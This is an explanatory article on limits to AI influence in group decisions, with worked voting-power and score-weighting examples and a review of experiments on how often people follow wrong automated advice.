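# Limits on AI influence in group and organisational decisions, and the evidence on whether people defer to AI advice

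## What is a limit on AI influence, and how is it meant to keep people in charge?

A limit on AI influence, or influence cap, is any rule that restricts how far an AI system's output may determine a decision. Organisations and lawmakers adopt such rules when they want to use a system without giving it the authority to decide. A company might let a system take part in board meetings but not vote. An examination board might count an automated mark for only a small part of the grade, and a statute might stop a public agency from acting on a computer's finding until an official has signed it.

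Suppose a four-person university committee decides which students to admit. In the first year, an AI system gives each application a score and a short recommendation, and the members read the file, look at the score and vote. The system has an advisory role, meaning that it gives information or a recommendation that people are formally free to reject. The next year, the university gives the system its own vote, which changes nothing when three or four members agree but settles the matter when they split two against two. In the third year, applications double, and the university lets the system admit every applicant above a certain score and reject the rest. The committee meets only to hear the totals. The system now has a decisive role, because its output settles the outcome, either alone or because the rules give people no way to decide otherwise.

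The middle year is hard to label because the system makes no difference on most files but decides the tied ones. How much power this gives it depends on how often the people split evenly. Formulas for voting power can express this.

Suppose the university then requires the dean to approve each rejection before the letter goes out. That puts a human in the loop, meaning a person must act before an automated output takes effect. In the terms that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes, the score is a prediction, "reject" is a recommendation, the committee's vote is a decision and the letter is its execution. The dean's approval comes late in this sequence, between decision and execution.

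Legal scholars use "human in the loop" more loosely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, whether or not that person can improve it. They chose this wide definition because the law often puts people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Other writers exclude people who merely rubber-stamp decisions, and courts and regulators have their own tests for when involvement is real. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on which steps of the process are counted. If software cuts 5,000 applications to 300 before anyone opens a file, the committee is in the loop for only those 300 applicants.

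### The forms a cap can take

Most caps belong to one of five types.

- No vote. The United Arab Emirates announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of its cabinet and federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*.
- One vote among several. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund presented an AI system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights, in Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025).
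- A ceiling on weight. A university could let an automated mark supply at most a fifth of an applicant's total score. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) states a similar rule for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members usually vote with blockchain tokens: the voting power of AI agents must not exceed a fixed fraction of the total. No current DAO enforces such a bound.
- A restriction by stage or direction. The system may act only as a second reader, after a person has marked the file, or it may flag a case but not reject it. Michigan moved to the flag-only form after a class action over MIDAS, its software for detecting unemployment fraud, when the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.
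- Use only when a person asks or objects. The system's assessment stays hidden until a committee member requests it, or until an applicant disputes the result.

An organisation can combine these and set the cap according to the stakes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes a ladder of this kind. AI may decide alone on routine work such as data entry, propose decisions under mandatory human supervision in tasks like content moderation, and only support the people who make the final decision where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. This assumes that restricting a system to support returns the decision to people, which needs a separate argument.

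### Why organisations and lawmakers want caps

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human in the loop rarely explain what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles. For example, a person may be there to slow a system down, to preserve a job, or to show that some action was taken. The public case for caps is based mostly on four reasons.

The most obvious purpose of keeping people involved is to correct the AI's output. They may catch a factual mistake, adjust a sound general rule to an unusual case, or notice a bias that came from the data. For instance, a risk calculator may assume that a blood transfusion is available, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate. With no person reviewing its decisions, MIDAS flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and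 began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not answer. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these findings were wrong. The figure was 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part, which is better but still poor.

A second purpose is accountability, so that someone answers for the outcome. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), others can fairly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. Participants in its experiment who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. An organisation can still blame someone in that position. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge", or a "moral crumple zone" when the blame also shields the technology and its makers. Crootof and colleagues cite the USS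 McCain, a US destroyer that collided after a confusing touchscreen let helmsmen transfer steering control without knowing it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then spent almost half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same navigation system.

People affected by a decision may also want to contest it, which requires reasons they can answer and someone who can listen. A person can give such reasons, which some complex models cannot, but reasons that a reviewer invents afterwards for a score nobody understands are of little use to the applicant. A stronger version of this view, influential in Europe, holds that a machine's judgement about something important in a person's life is an affront to dignity, however good the judgement is. The weaker version requires only what human involvement makes possible, such as attention to individual circumstances and a real chance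 to object.

Legitimacy concerns who has the right to decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend "role-reversible" judgement. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they argue that a democratic rule of law requires that anyone who dispenses justice could also be subject to it. No software meets that requirement. The corporate counterpart is that shareholders appoint directors, who owe duties to the company and can lose their seats. There is some evidence that the public cares who decides. In a study cited by Crootof and colleagues, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that the perceived legitimacy of a legal decision fell as AI involvement rose, but people cared far more about whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party.

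If an AI system comes to make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, the argument for keeping people in charge so they can correct its mistakes weakens and may reverse, but the argument from legitimacy is unaffected. This is one reason people disagree about handing decisions to more capable AI.

### What has to be true for a cap to work

A cap limits formal power. When the admissions system has no vote, the rules guarantee that four people's votes produce the result, but not that those people judge independently of the system. If all four always vote as the score recommends, a different score would have changed the outcome, just as it would have in the year when the system decided alone. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, similarly concludes that a process is in effect automated when an operator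 accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The regulator wants organisations to presume this is happening wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations.

So there is a gap between limiting the system's formal power and keeping people in charge, and people have to fill it. A cap preserves their authority only if they

1. form a judgement of their own,
2. can detect the system's errors,
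3. are willing to dissent, and
4. have the time and power to make dissent count.

Independent judgement is harder to keep than it sounds, because a score influences readers before they consciously decide to trust it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending next to the case file. The judge anchors on the number, noticing the facts that fit it and overlooking others. A committee member who has read the score first may sincerely but wrongly report an independent view.

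To detect an error, a member who disagrees with the score has to work out whether they or the system is mistaken. That takes a rough knowledge of what the system measures, where it tends to fail and what an intervention would do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working.

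People's willingness to override an AI system depends on how much trouble it causes them. If overriding the system requires a report and following it does not, people who lack a ready explanation may let an output stand that they believe is wrong. Sterz and colleagues also point to conflicts of role. A personnel manager told to invite only the best candidates and also to correct unfairness in the ranking may find that correcting it means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

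Dissent must also be able to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody considers. When England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. People also need enough time to disagree. A committee member who has forty seconds per file has the right to do so but very little opportunity.

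The four conditions overlap heavily with those Sterz and colleagues set for effective human oversight: causal power, adequate knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control includes staying attentive, which can be impossible for a normal person if the monitoring job is dull enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts their list and adds advice from the study of work, on the ground that people oversee better when the job feels meaningful and they can master it. Perhaps most usefully, Sterz and colleagues also treat causal power, knowledge and self-control as what makes a person morally responsible. If they are right, a cap fails when its human reviewers lack these things, because the reviewers neither control the decision nor deserve blame for it.

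In a group, only enough members to carry a vote have to meet all four conditions. Frequent agreement with a system does not prove that a cap has failed, because people who read every file carefully will mostly agree with good advice. The test of a cap is how people respond to bad advice.

The forms of cap depend on the conditions to different degrees. A no-vote rule needs all of them. A second-reader rule secures independent judgement by having the person mark first, at least until they go back to revise the mark. A ceiling on weight limits the system's direct share of the mark whatever people do, but human markers can still drift towards the automated mark, giving the system more influence than the rules allow. Flag-only rules protect applicants from automatic rejection but do nothing about cases the system fails to flag. A system that answers only on request depends on people recognising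 when they need it.

Whether caps keep people in charge is therefore largely an empirical question, and the evidence on how people treat automated advice is relevant to these four conditions.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly. The bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the admissions committee overlooks a forged transcript that the software passed. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when the software misreads a foreign grading scale and the committee rejects the applicant even though the correct conversion is in the file.

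Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people never look at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, they look at it and may even reach the right answer, but still defer to the machine. Making the evidence easier to find should help with the weak form but may do nothing for the strong one. They count deference as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, so a person who follows bad advice with no means of knowing better has made an error but has not shown the bias.

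Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake. A committee that stops reading the scores after one embarrassing admission may be showing algorithm aversion, if the scores were still better than its own judgement. People can also follow advice that fits what they already believe and ignore the rest, which is called selective adherence.

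Some deference has little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom thought risk-assessment tools were not particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Training these people to spot the tools' errors would change little, since they already doubt the tools.

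## How can an AI system's share of a decision be measured?

An AI system's formal weight is the share of votes or points the rules assign it. Its effective influence is how much the outcome would change if its output were different or absent. Either can be much larger than the other. How to measure the gap depends on whether the system casts votes, adds points to a score or gives advice.

### Votes

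In the admissions committee's second year, the system's vote was pivotal, meaning that it changed the result given how the others voted, only when the four members split two against two. Four people can vote in 16 patterns, six of which are ties. If each member is equally likely to vote for or against an applicant, independently of the others, the system is therefore pivotal in 37.5 per cent of cases, although it holds only a fifth of the votes.

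Political scientists call this figure the Banzhaf index, after an American lawyer who studied weighted voting. *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) defines a person's voting power as the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which that person could change the outcome by changing their vote. Banzhaf counted every combination as equally likely because nobody can say in advance which ones will occur. He calculated that a voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a citizen in another part of the country under the Electoral College. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946, but other researchers overlooked it and reinvented it several times (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*).

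More votes do not always bring more power. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Each of the first three can decide the outcome half the time, but the fourth never can, because its two votes cannot change the result however the others divide. An AI system with those two votes would take part in the decision but have no power over it.

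If seven people and an AI system have one vote each on a board, and a motion needs five votes to pass, the system is pivotal when exactly four of the seven people vote yes. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, that happens in 35 of the 128 possible voting patterns, or about 27 per cent of the time.

Suppose two of the directors always vote as the system does, so that the three form a bloc and only five directors decide for themselves. The bloc determines the result whenever two, three or four of those five vote yes, which happens in 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 of the 32 possible voting patterns, or about 78 per cent. The system's formal weight is still one vote in eight. Each independent director is pivotal only 16 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent.

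Removing an AI system's vote may do little to reduce its influence. Suppose the system only advises a board of seven directors, where four votes carry a motion and three directors always follow the advice. The advice then decides the outcome unless the other four directors all vote the same way. They do so in two of their 16 possible voting patterns, so the advice is decisive in the other 14, or about 88 per cent.

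The table extends both examples. It gives the chance that reversing the system's output would reverse the board's decision.

| Directors who always follow the system | System votes (board of eight) | System only advises (board of seven) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0% |
| One | 55% | 31% |
| Two | 78% | 63% |
| Three | 94% | 88% |
| Four | 100% | 100% |

A no-vote rule therefore makes the largest difference on boards where few people defer, which are also the boards that need it least.

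Standard power indices cannot show an adviser's influence because they start from the votes cast. Rusinowska and de Swart (2007), in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, examine an alternative that separates each person's inclination from their final vote. A person's score is the share of cases in which the group decides in line with their inclination, minus the share in which it decides against it. In their example, a family approves a proposal only if both parents say yes, but the father always votes as the mother is inclined to. The mother scores 1 and the father 0, and Rusinowska and de Swart call her a hidden dictator. By the same formula, the adviser to the board of seven scores 15/16 − 1/16 = 14/16. The three directors who follow it score zero, although each has a vote.

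Each figure is a member's chance of changing the result, so the figures need not add up to 100 per cent. On the board of eight, they add up to 219 per cent. Researchers often rescale them to add up to 100, which Felsenthal and Machover regard as a source of error. For example, suppose a three-person committee that must be unanimous gains a fourth voting member, and three yes votes are still enough. Each original member's share of the total power falls from a third to a quarter, but their chance of being pivotal rises from one in four to three in eight.

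The Shapley-Shubik index is a rival measure. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) explains that it depends on the number of orders of support in which a voter is pivotal. Felsenthal and Machover trace it to a different idea of power, the share of a prize that a voter can expect when the winners divide it. A limit on AI influence concerns control over the outcome, so the Banzhaf approach fits it better.

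Gelman and colleagues tested the even-odds voting assumption on American and European election results and rejected it, because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. Their evidence comes from elections rather than boardrooms, but directors who read the same papers also tend to agree, and to make the same mistakes. If each director independently votes yes 90 per cent of the time, the AI member on the board of eight is pivotal in only 2 per cent of votes. If two directors always vote with the AI, the three are pivotal in 41 per cent of votes, because when they vote no, the motion needs a yes from all five other directors. The even-odds model therefore greatly overstates the power of a lone vote on a board that usually agrees, though a bloc keeps much of its power.

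Banzhaf stated that the index describes power inherent in the rules, not anyone's actual ability to sway a particular election. He thought this was the right basis for judging whether a voting system is fair. For judging an influence cap, the index is only a baseline. The main worry there is deference that is not written into the rules, so the assessment also needs information about who follows whom.

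### Scores

Suppose the university now computes a total for each applicant, giving the AI score a weight of 30 per cent and a human mark a weight of 70 per cent. The human markers are cautious and keep their marks close together, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 points. The AI scores vary much more, with a standard deviation of 20.

After weighting, a typical difference in the AI score moves the total by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, and a typical difference in the human mark moves it by 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points. Squaring these numbers gives the variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, which is 36 for the AI score and 7.84 for the human mark. If the two scores are independent, the AI score accounts for 36 of the combined 43.84, or about 82 per cent of the variation in the totals. An applicant with 80 from the system and 66 from the markers gets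 70.2. One with 60 from the system and 74 from the markers gets 69.8 and ranks lower, even though the markers' 8-point gap is twice the typical difference in human marks.

Psychometricians worked this out for test scores more than fifty years ago. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, credit Stanley and Wang with the idea of an "effective weight", which is the covariance between a weighted component and the total, divided by the variance of the total:

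effective weight = cov(*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, *y*) / var(*y*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the component, *w*ᵢ its stated weight and *y* the total. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff equally on publications, teaching and administration. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, they supply seven-ninths of the variance in the result. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six well-known indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the components' actual importance.

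The obvious fix is to rescale both scores to the same spread before combining them. In the admissions case, this cuts the AI score's contribution from 82 per cent to about 16 per cent, which is 0.3² as a share of 0.3² + 0.7². A rule that caps the system at "30 per cent" could therefore permit either result unless it also fixes the spread of the scores. Rescaling works poorly when a few scores are extreme, and if the university uses each year's own average and spread, the same score means different things in different years.

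It also doesn't deal with correlation. In the dean's second case, all three scores have equal variance, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7. Teaching and administration each explain about 66 per cent of the variation in the final rating, while publications explain 23 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because they overlap. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) describes the result as unknown implicit weights, which nobody chose and which come from how the components vary together. Paruolo and colleagues found that for most of the indices, no set of non-negative weights would give the components the importance their designers intended.

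A correlation between an AI score and the human mark is also ambiguous. The two may agree because both identify strong applicants, or because the markers looked at the score first. The totals look the same either way, so telling these explanations apart requires measuring how much the markers changed their marks after seeing the score.

### Advice about a number

Psychologists measure this movement in judge-adviser experiments. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

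weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

The weight on advice measures how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a marker first gives an essay 60, sees an automated mark of 80 and settles on 65, the marker has moved 5 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the marker ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the marker adopted it completely. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997, which Yaniv later refined.

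Combining this with the admissions formula gives a better measure of the system's influence. Suppose every marker sees the AI score and moves a quarter of the way towards it. The system's weight in the total is then its official 30 per cent plus a quarter of the markers' 70 per cent, or 47.5 per cent. With the original spreads, it accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance in the totals, up from 82, even though no marker has deferred very much and nobody has broken the rule.

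The measure has several limitations. A marker who reacts against the automated 80 by lowering the mark from 60 to 55 also scores 0.25, unless the researcher records the direction of the change. When the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and when the two are nearly equal, tiny changes produce huge values. The measure also doesn't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice. It is of little use for yes-or-no decisions, where a person can only keep their answer or switch. For these, researchers use the switch fraction, which is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the system's answer.

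### Overrides and agreement

Most organisations never record a first judgement. They usually have an override rate instead, which is the share of cases in which people decide against the system's recommendation.

Suppose a tool makes recommendations in 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If its reviewers override 50 recommendations, the override rate is 5 per cent, but the number of wrong decisions depends on which ones they override. At best, every override corrects an error, so the reviewers catch half of the errors and 50 remain. If they choose at random, they will correct about five errors and overturn about 45 sound recommendations, leaving about 140 wrong decisions, compared with 100 for the tool alone. At worst, every override is mistaken and 150 decisions are wrong.

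The override rate gives the maximum number of errors people can have caught, but this is useful only to someone who knows how many errors the tool made. A low rate is alarming if the tool often errs, whereas if it errs in only ten of 1,000 cases, careful reviewers would seldom have reason to override it.

High agreement between a reviewer and an AI tool is hard to interpret because the two can agree independently. If each is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases even if the reviewer never sees the tool's output. They will both be right in 81 per cent and both wrong in 1 per cent. Some files are hard for anybody, so the two will share some errors, which raises agreement further. A reviewer who accepts every output agrees in 100 per cent of cases, but an observer who sees only a rate of 95 per cent cannot tell how much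 of it is deference.

An organisation can measure an AI system's influence on decisions by withholding its advice in some cases. The system assesses every file, but reviewers see its recommendations in only half of them, chosen at random. If reviewers agree with the system in 82 per cent of files when its recommendations are hidden and 95 per cent when they are visible, showing the advice raised agreement by 13 percentage points, and the other 82 points would have occurred without it. Comparing how often reviewers are right in each half also shows whether the advice helped.

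A second method is to plant errors. The organisation attaches wrong recommendations to some files for which it knows the correct answer, and counts how many the reviewers accept. It also needs a comparison group, because people make mistakes without advice too. If reviewers accept 45 per cent of the planted errors, but colleagues who see the same files with no advice make the same mistake in 30 per cent, the bad advice accounts for 15 percentage points.

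Withholding the output shows what happens when it is absent, and planting errors shows what happens when it is different, so together the two methods match the definition of effective influence. But withholding a good tool may harm the people whose files are reviewed without it. Planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, and someone must intercept the resulting decisions before they reach an applicant or a patient. Reviewers who know about the test may also pay more attention than usual.

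### Measuring influence on doctors

Campagner and colleagues used a different design, in which each doctor answers before and after seeing the advice. They report on 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions in four diagnostic studies, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people. Three of the studies used simulated AI systems whose accuracy the researchers had set, and the fourth, on X-rays, used a trained model.

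For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The four most informative are those in which the doctor's first answer differs from the AI's. If the AI is right, the doctor either switches to the right answer or keeps the wrong one, and if the AI is wrong, the doctor either keeps the right answer or switches to the wrong one. A doctor who always follows the AI ends up right in every case of the first kind and wrong in every case of the second.

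Campagner and colleagues also calculate an influence index. They take the agreement between the AI and the doctors' final answers, subtract the agreement between the AI and the doctors' first answers, and correct both for chance agreement. A value above zero means that seeing the AI's advice moved the doctors' answers towards it.

| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement with AI | Recommendations that brought a switch to the AI's answer | Influence index |
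|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |
| All | 330 (as reported) | – | 79% | 7% | 0.14 |

Final agreement between the doctors and the AI was high in all four studies, but most of it existed before the doctors saw any advice. Across the studies, they ended up agreeing with the AI in 79 per cent of cases, but only 7 per cent of recommendations led them to switch to its answer. In the MRI study, the radiologists were right 79 per cent of the time unaided, and the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the radiologists and the AI would agree in about 67 per cent of cases without any advice. Their final agreement was 71 per cent.

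The 7 per cent can also mislead, because it counts the many cases in which the doctor already agreed with the AI. The published figures imply that the doctors first disagreed in roughly 27 per cent of cases, so they switched to the AI's answer in about a quarter of their disagreements. Novices reading heart traces switched much more often, after 25 per cent of recommendations, which works out at more than half of their disagreements. Experts switched after 6 per cent of recommendations.

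Doctors were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. Those who began with the right answer and received wrong advice kept their answer roughly five times as often as they switched. Those who began with the wrong answer and received correct advice kept theirs about twice as often as they switched. The MRI radiologists were the least willing to change their answers. Campagner and colleagues estimate that the advice still prevented one error for about every 11 decisions overall. When clinicians and the AI agreed on a heart trace, both were wrong 27 per cent of the time.

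Some of the numbers call for caution. About 12,000 of the decisions came from endoscopy, so it dominates the combined results, while the X-ray study had seven doctors and 12 images. The influence index for MRI is zero overall but positive in every subgroup, which is odd. Another metric, "appropriate reliance", averaged only 0.51 out of 1, but it is a harsh test. When a doctor is right and the AI agrees, the doctor scores only by becoming more confident, so an expert who was already certain scores nothing. Campagner and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they present the studies mainly as a demonstration of the method.

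The design may also make doctors look more independent than they are at work. Every participant had to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. Many real systems show the score together with the file, so the user never forms a separate first judgement to compare with the final one. Withholding the advice at random is the better test in those workplaces.

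## How often do people follow wrong advice that they are free to reject?

In experiments, people accept wrong advice from automated systems in 8 to 69 per cent of cases. Some of that spread comes from differences between tasks and people, and some from how researchers count.

A person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already, or may have had no way to tell it was wrong. The clearest sign that advice did harm is a negative consultation, in which someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for a wrong one. Goddard and colleagues proposed this as a measure of automation bias in 2012, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology. The measure requires a record of the person's first answer. Campagner and colleagues had such a record, and the doctors in their studies gave up a right answer after wrong advice in about one case in six. Several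 of the best-known experiments have no record of first answers, so they need a comparison group to isolate the effect of the advice.

### Simulated cockpits

Much of the early research was about flying, because the aviation industry had automated cockpits partly to reduce human error. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested whether automation also caused new errors.

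Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a basic simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map never were.

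Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Students with the aid obeyed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six, and only one obeyed none.

The aid still improved the overall results. The averages below come from Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research.

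| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | – |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid was right on 88 events, and the students who used it were right on 88.7. They corrected between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five events wrong that the aid got right. Taking the aid away would have prevented the errors it caused but lowered the students' total score by five events.

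On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. The students who made the most errors tended to believe that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, and then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. When an organisation asks its reviewers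 whether they checked the evidence, they may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that they did.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, or poor monitoring of automation, together with research on biased decisions. They offered an explanation based on attention, concluding that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The simulator fits this description well, because the joystick needed constant attention and the automation seemed to be taking care of the gauges.

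However, a heavy workload cannot be the whole explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites later work that found automation bias in people who had only one task, and suggests that difficulty verifying the output may be enough to cause it.

### Errors that are hard to spot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an annotation experiment as evidence of automation bias. For that experiment, described in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people through the paid research platform Prolific to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote these figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables, one at a time, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

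People accepted some kinds of error much more often than others. They accepted 18 per cent of figures with a mistake in the digits and about 23 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category. They accepted 69 per cent of figures that broke a rule about which emissions to count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

The 69 per cent is not good evidence of blind trust in the AI. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it. The same people accepted a wrong figure and rejected this correct one, apparently because they did not understand the accounting. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so we cannot tell how many of the errors people would have made on their own.

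Beck and colleagues varied how much effort it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The safety report mentions this result but not the results for accuracy. The second group also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66, though the difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics.

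### Soldiers and civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a series of experiments with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After giving a first answer, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

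Participants changed their first answer in 23 per cent of the rounds. This figure combines switches after good and bad advice, so it measures how easily people change their minds rather than how often the advice misled them. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, about what they would have got by tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to a first answer.

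Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where enough of the aircraft was visible to identify it, the cadets switched to the AI's answer after an estimated 8 per cent of its wrong recommendations, while the civilians did so after 18 per cent.

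These percentages count every wrong recommendation, including those that matched a person's own wrong answer and so could not have changed it. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were about that accurate, the cadets gave up a right answer in roughly one case in nine and the civilians in roughly one in three. The doctors in Campagner and colleagues' study did so in one case in six.

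Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, may explain the cadets' results. The gap between cadets and civilians remained after they adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. But the cadets were not assigned to West Point at random. The civilians also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025. The experiment shows that some groups are much harder to mislead than others, but it does not establish why.

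### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

People who defer to a wrong AI recommendation might also have deferred to a wrong colleague, in which case a cap on AI influence would address only part of the problem. To separate deference to AI from deference to advice in general, researchers give people identical advice and change only whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

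Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's five answers, a list of which ones were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave their own mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

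The teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, and 1.59 points when it was attributed to AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The label made no measurable difference for the lenient mark.

Most of the teachers' error was present without the AI label, although the 22 per cent figure has drawn attention to the label. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points off, and one who followed the list would have been exactly right. When the mark carried a colleague's name, the average teacher was still almost halfway between the two. Some of this error may reflect the teachers' own views on marking, which cannot be separated from the effect of the suggestion because every teacher saw one. The AI label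 added only about a tenth of the original three-point error.

The direction of the effect may matter more than its size. The AI label made human review worse only when the error hurt the student. If the same is true of hiring or university admissions, reviewers would be slower to correct a low score given to a good applicant if it came from an AI system than if it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. Their evidence for this is weak, because they asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks. On average, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague, and they were, on balance, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all.

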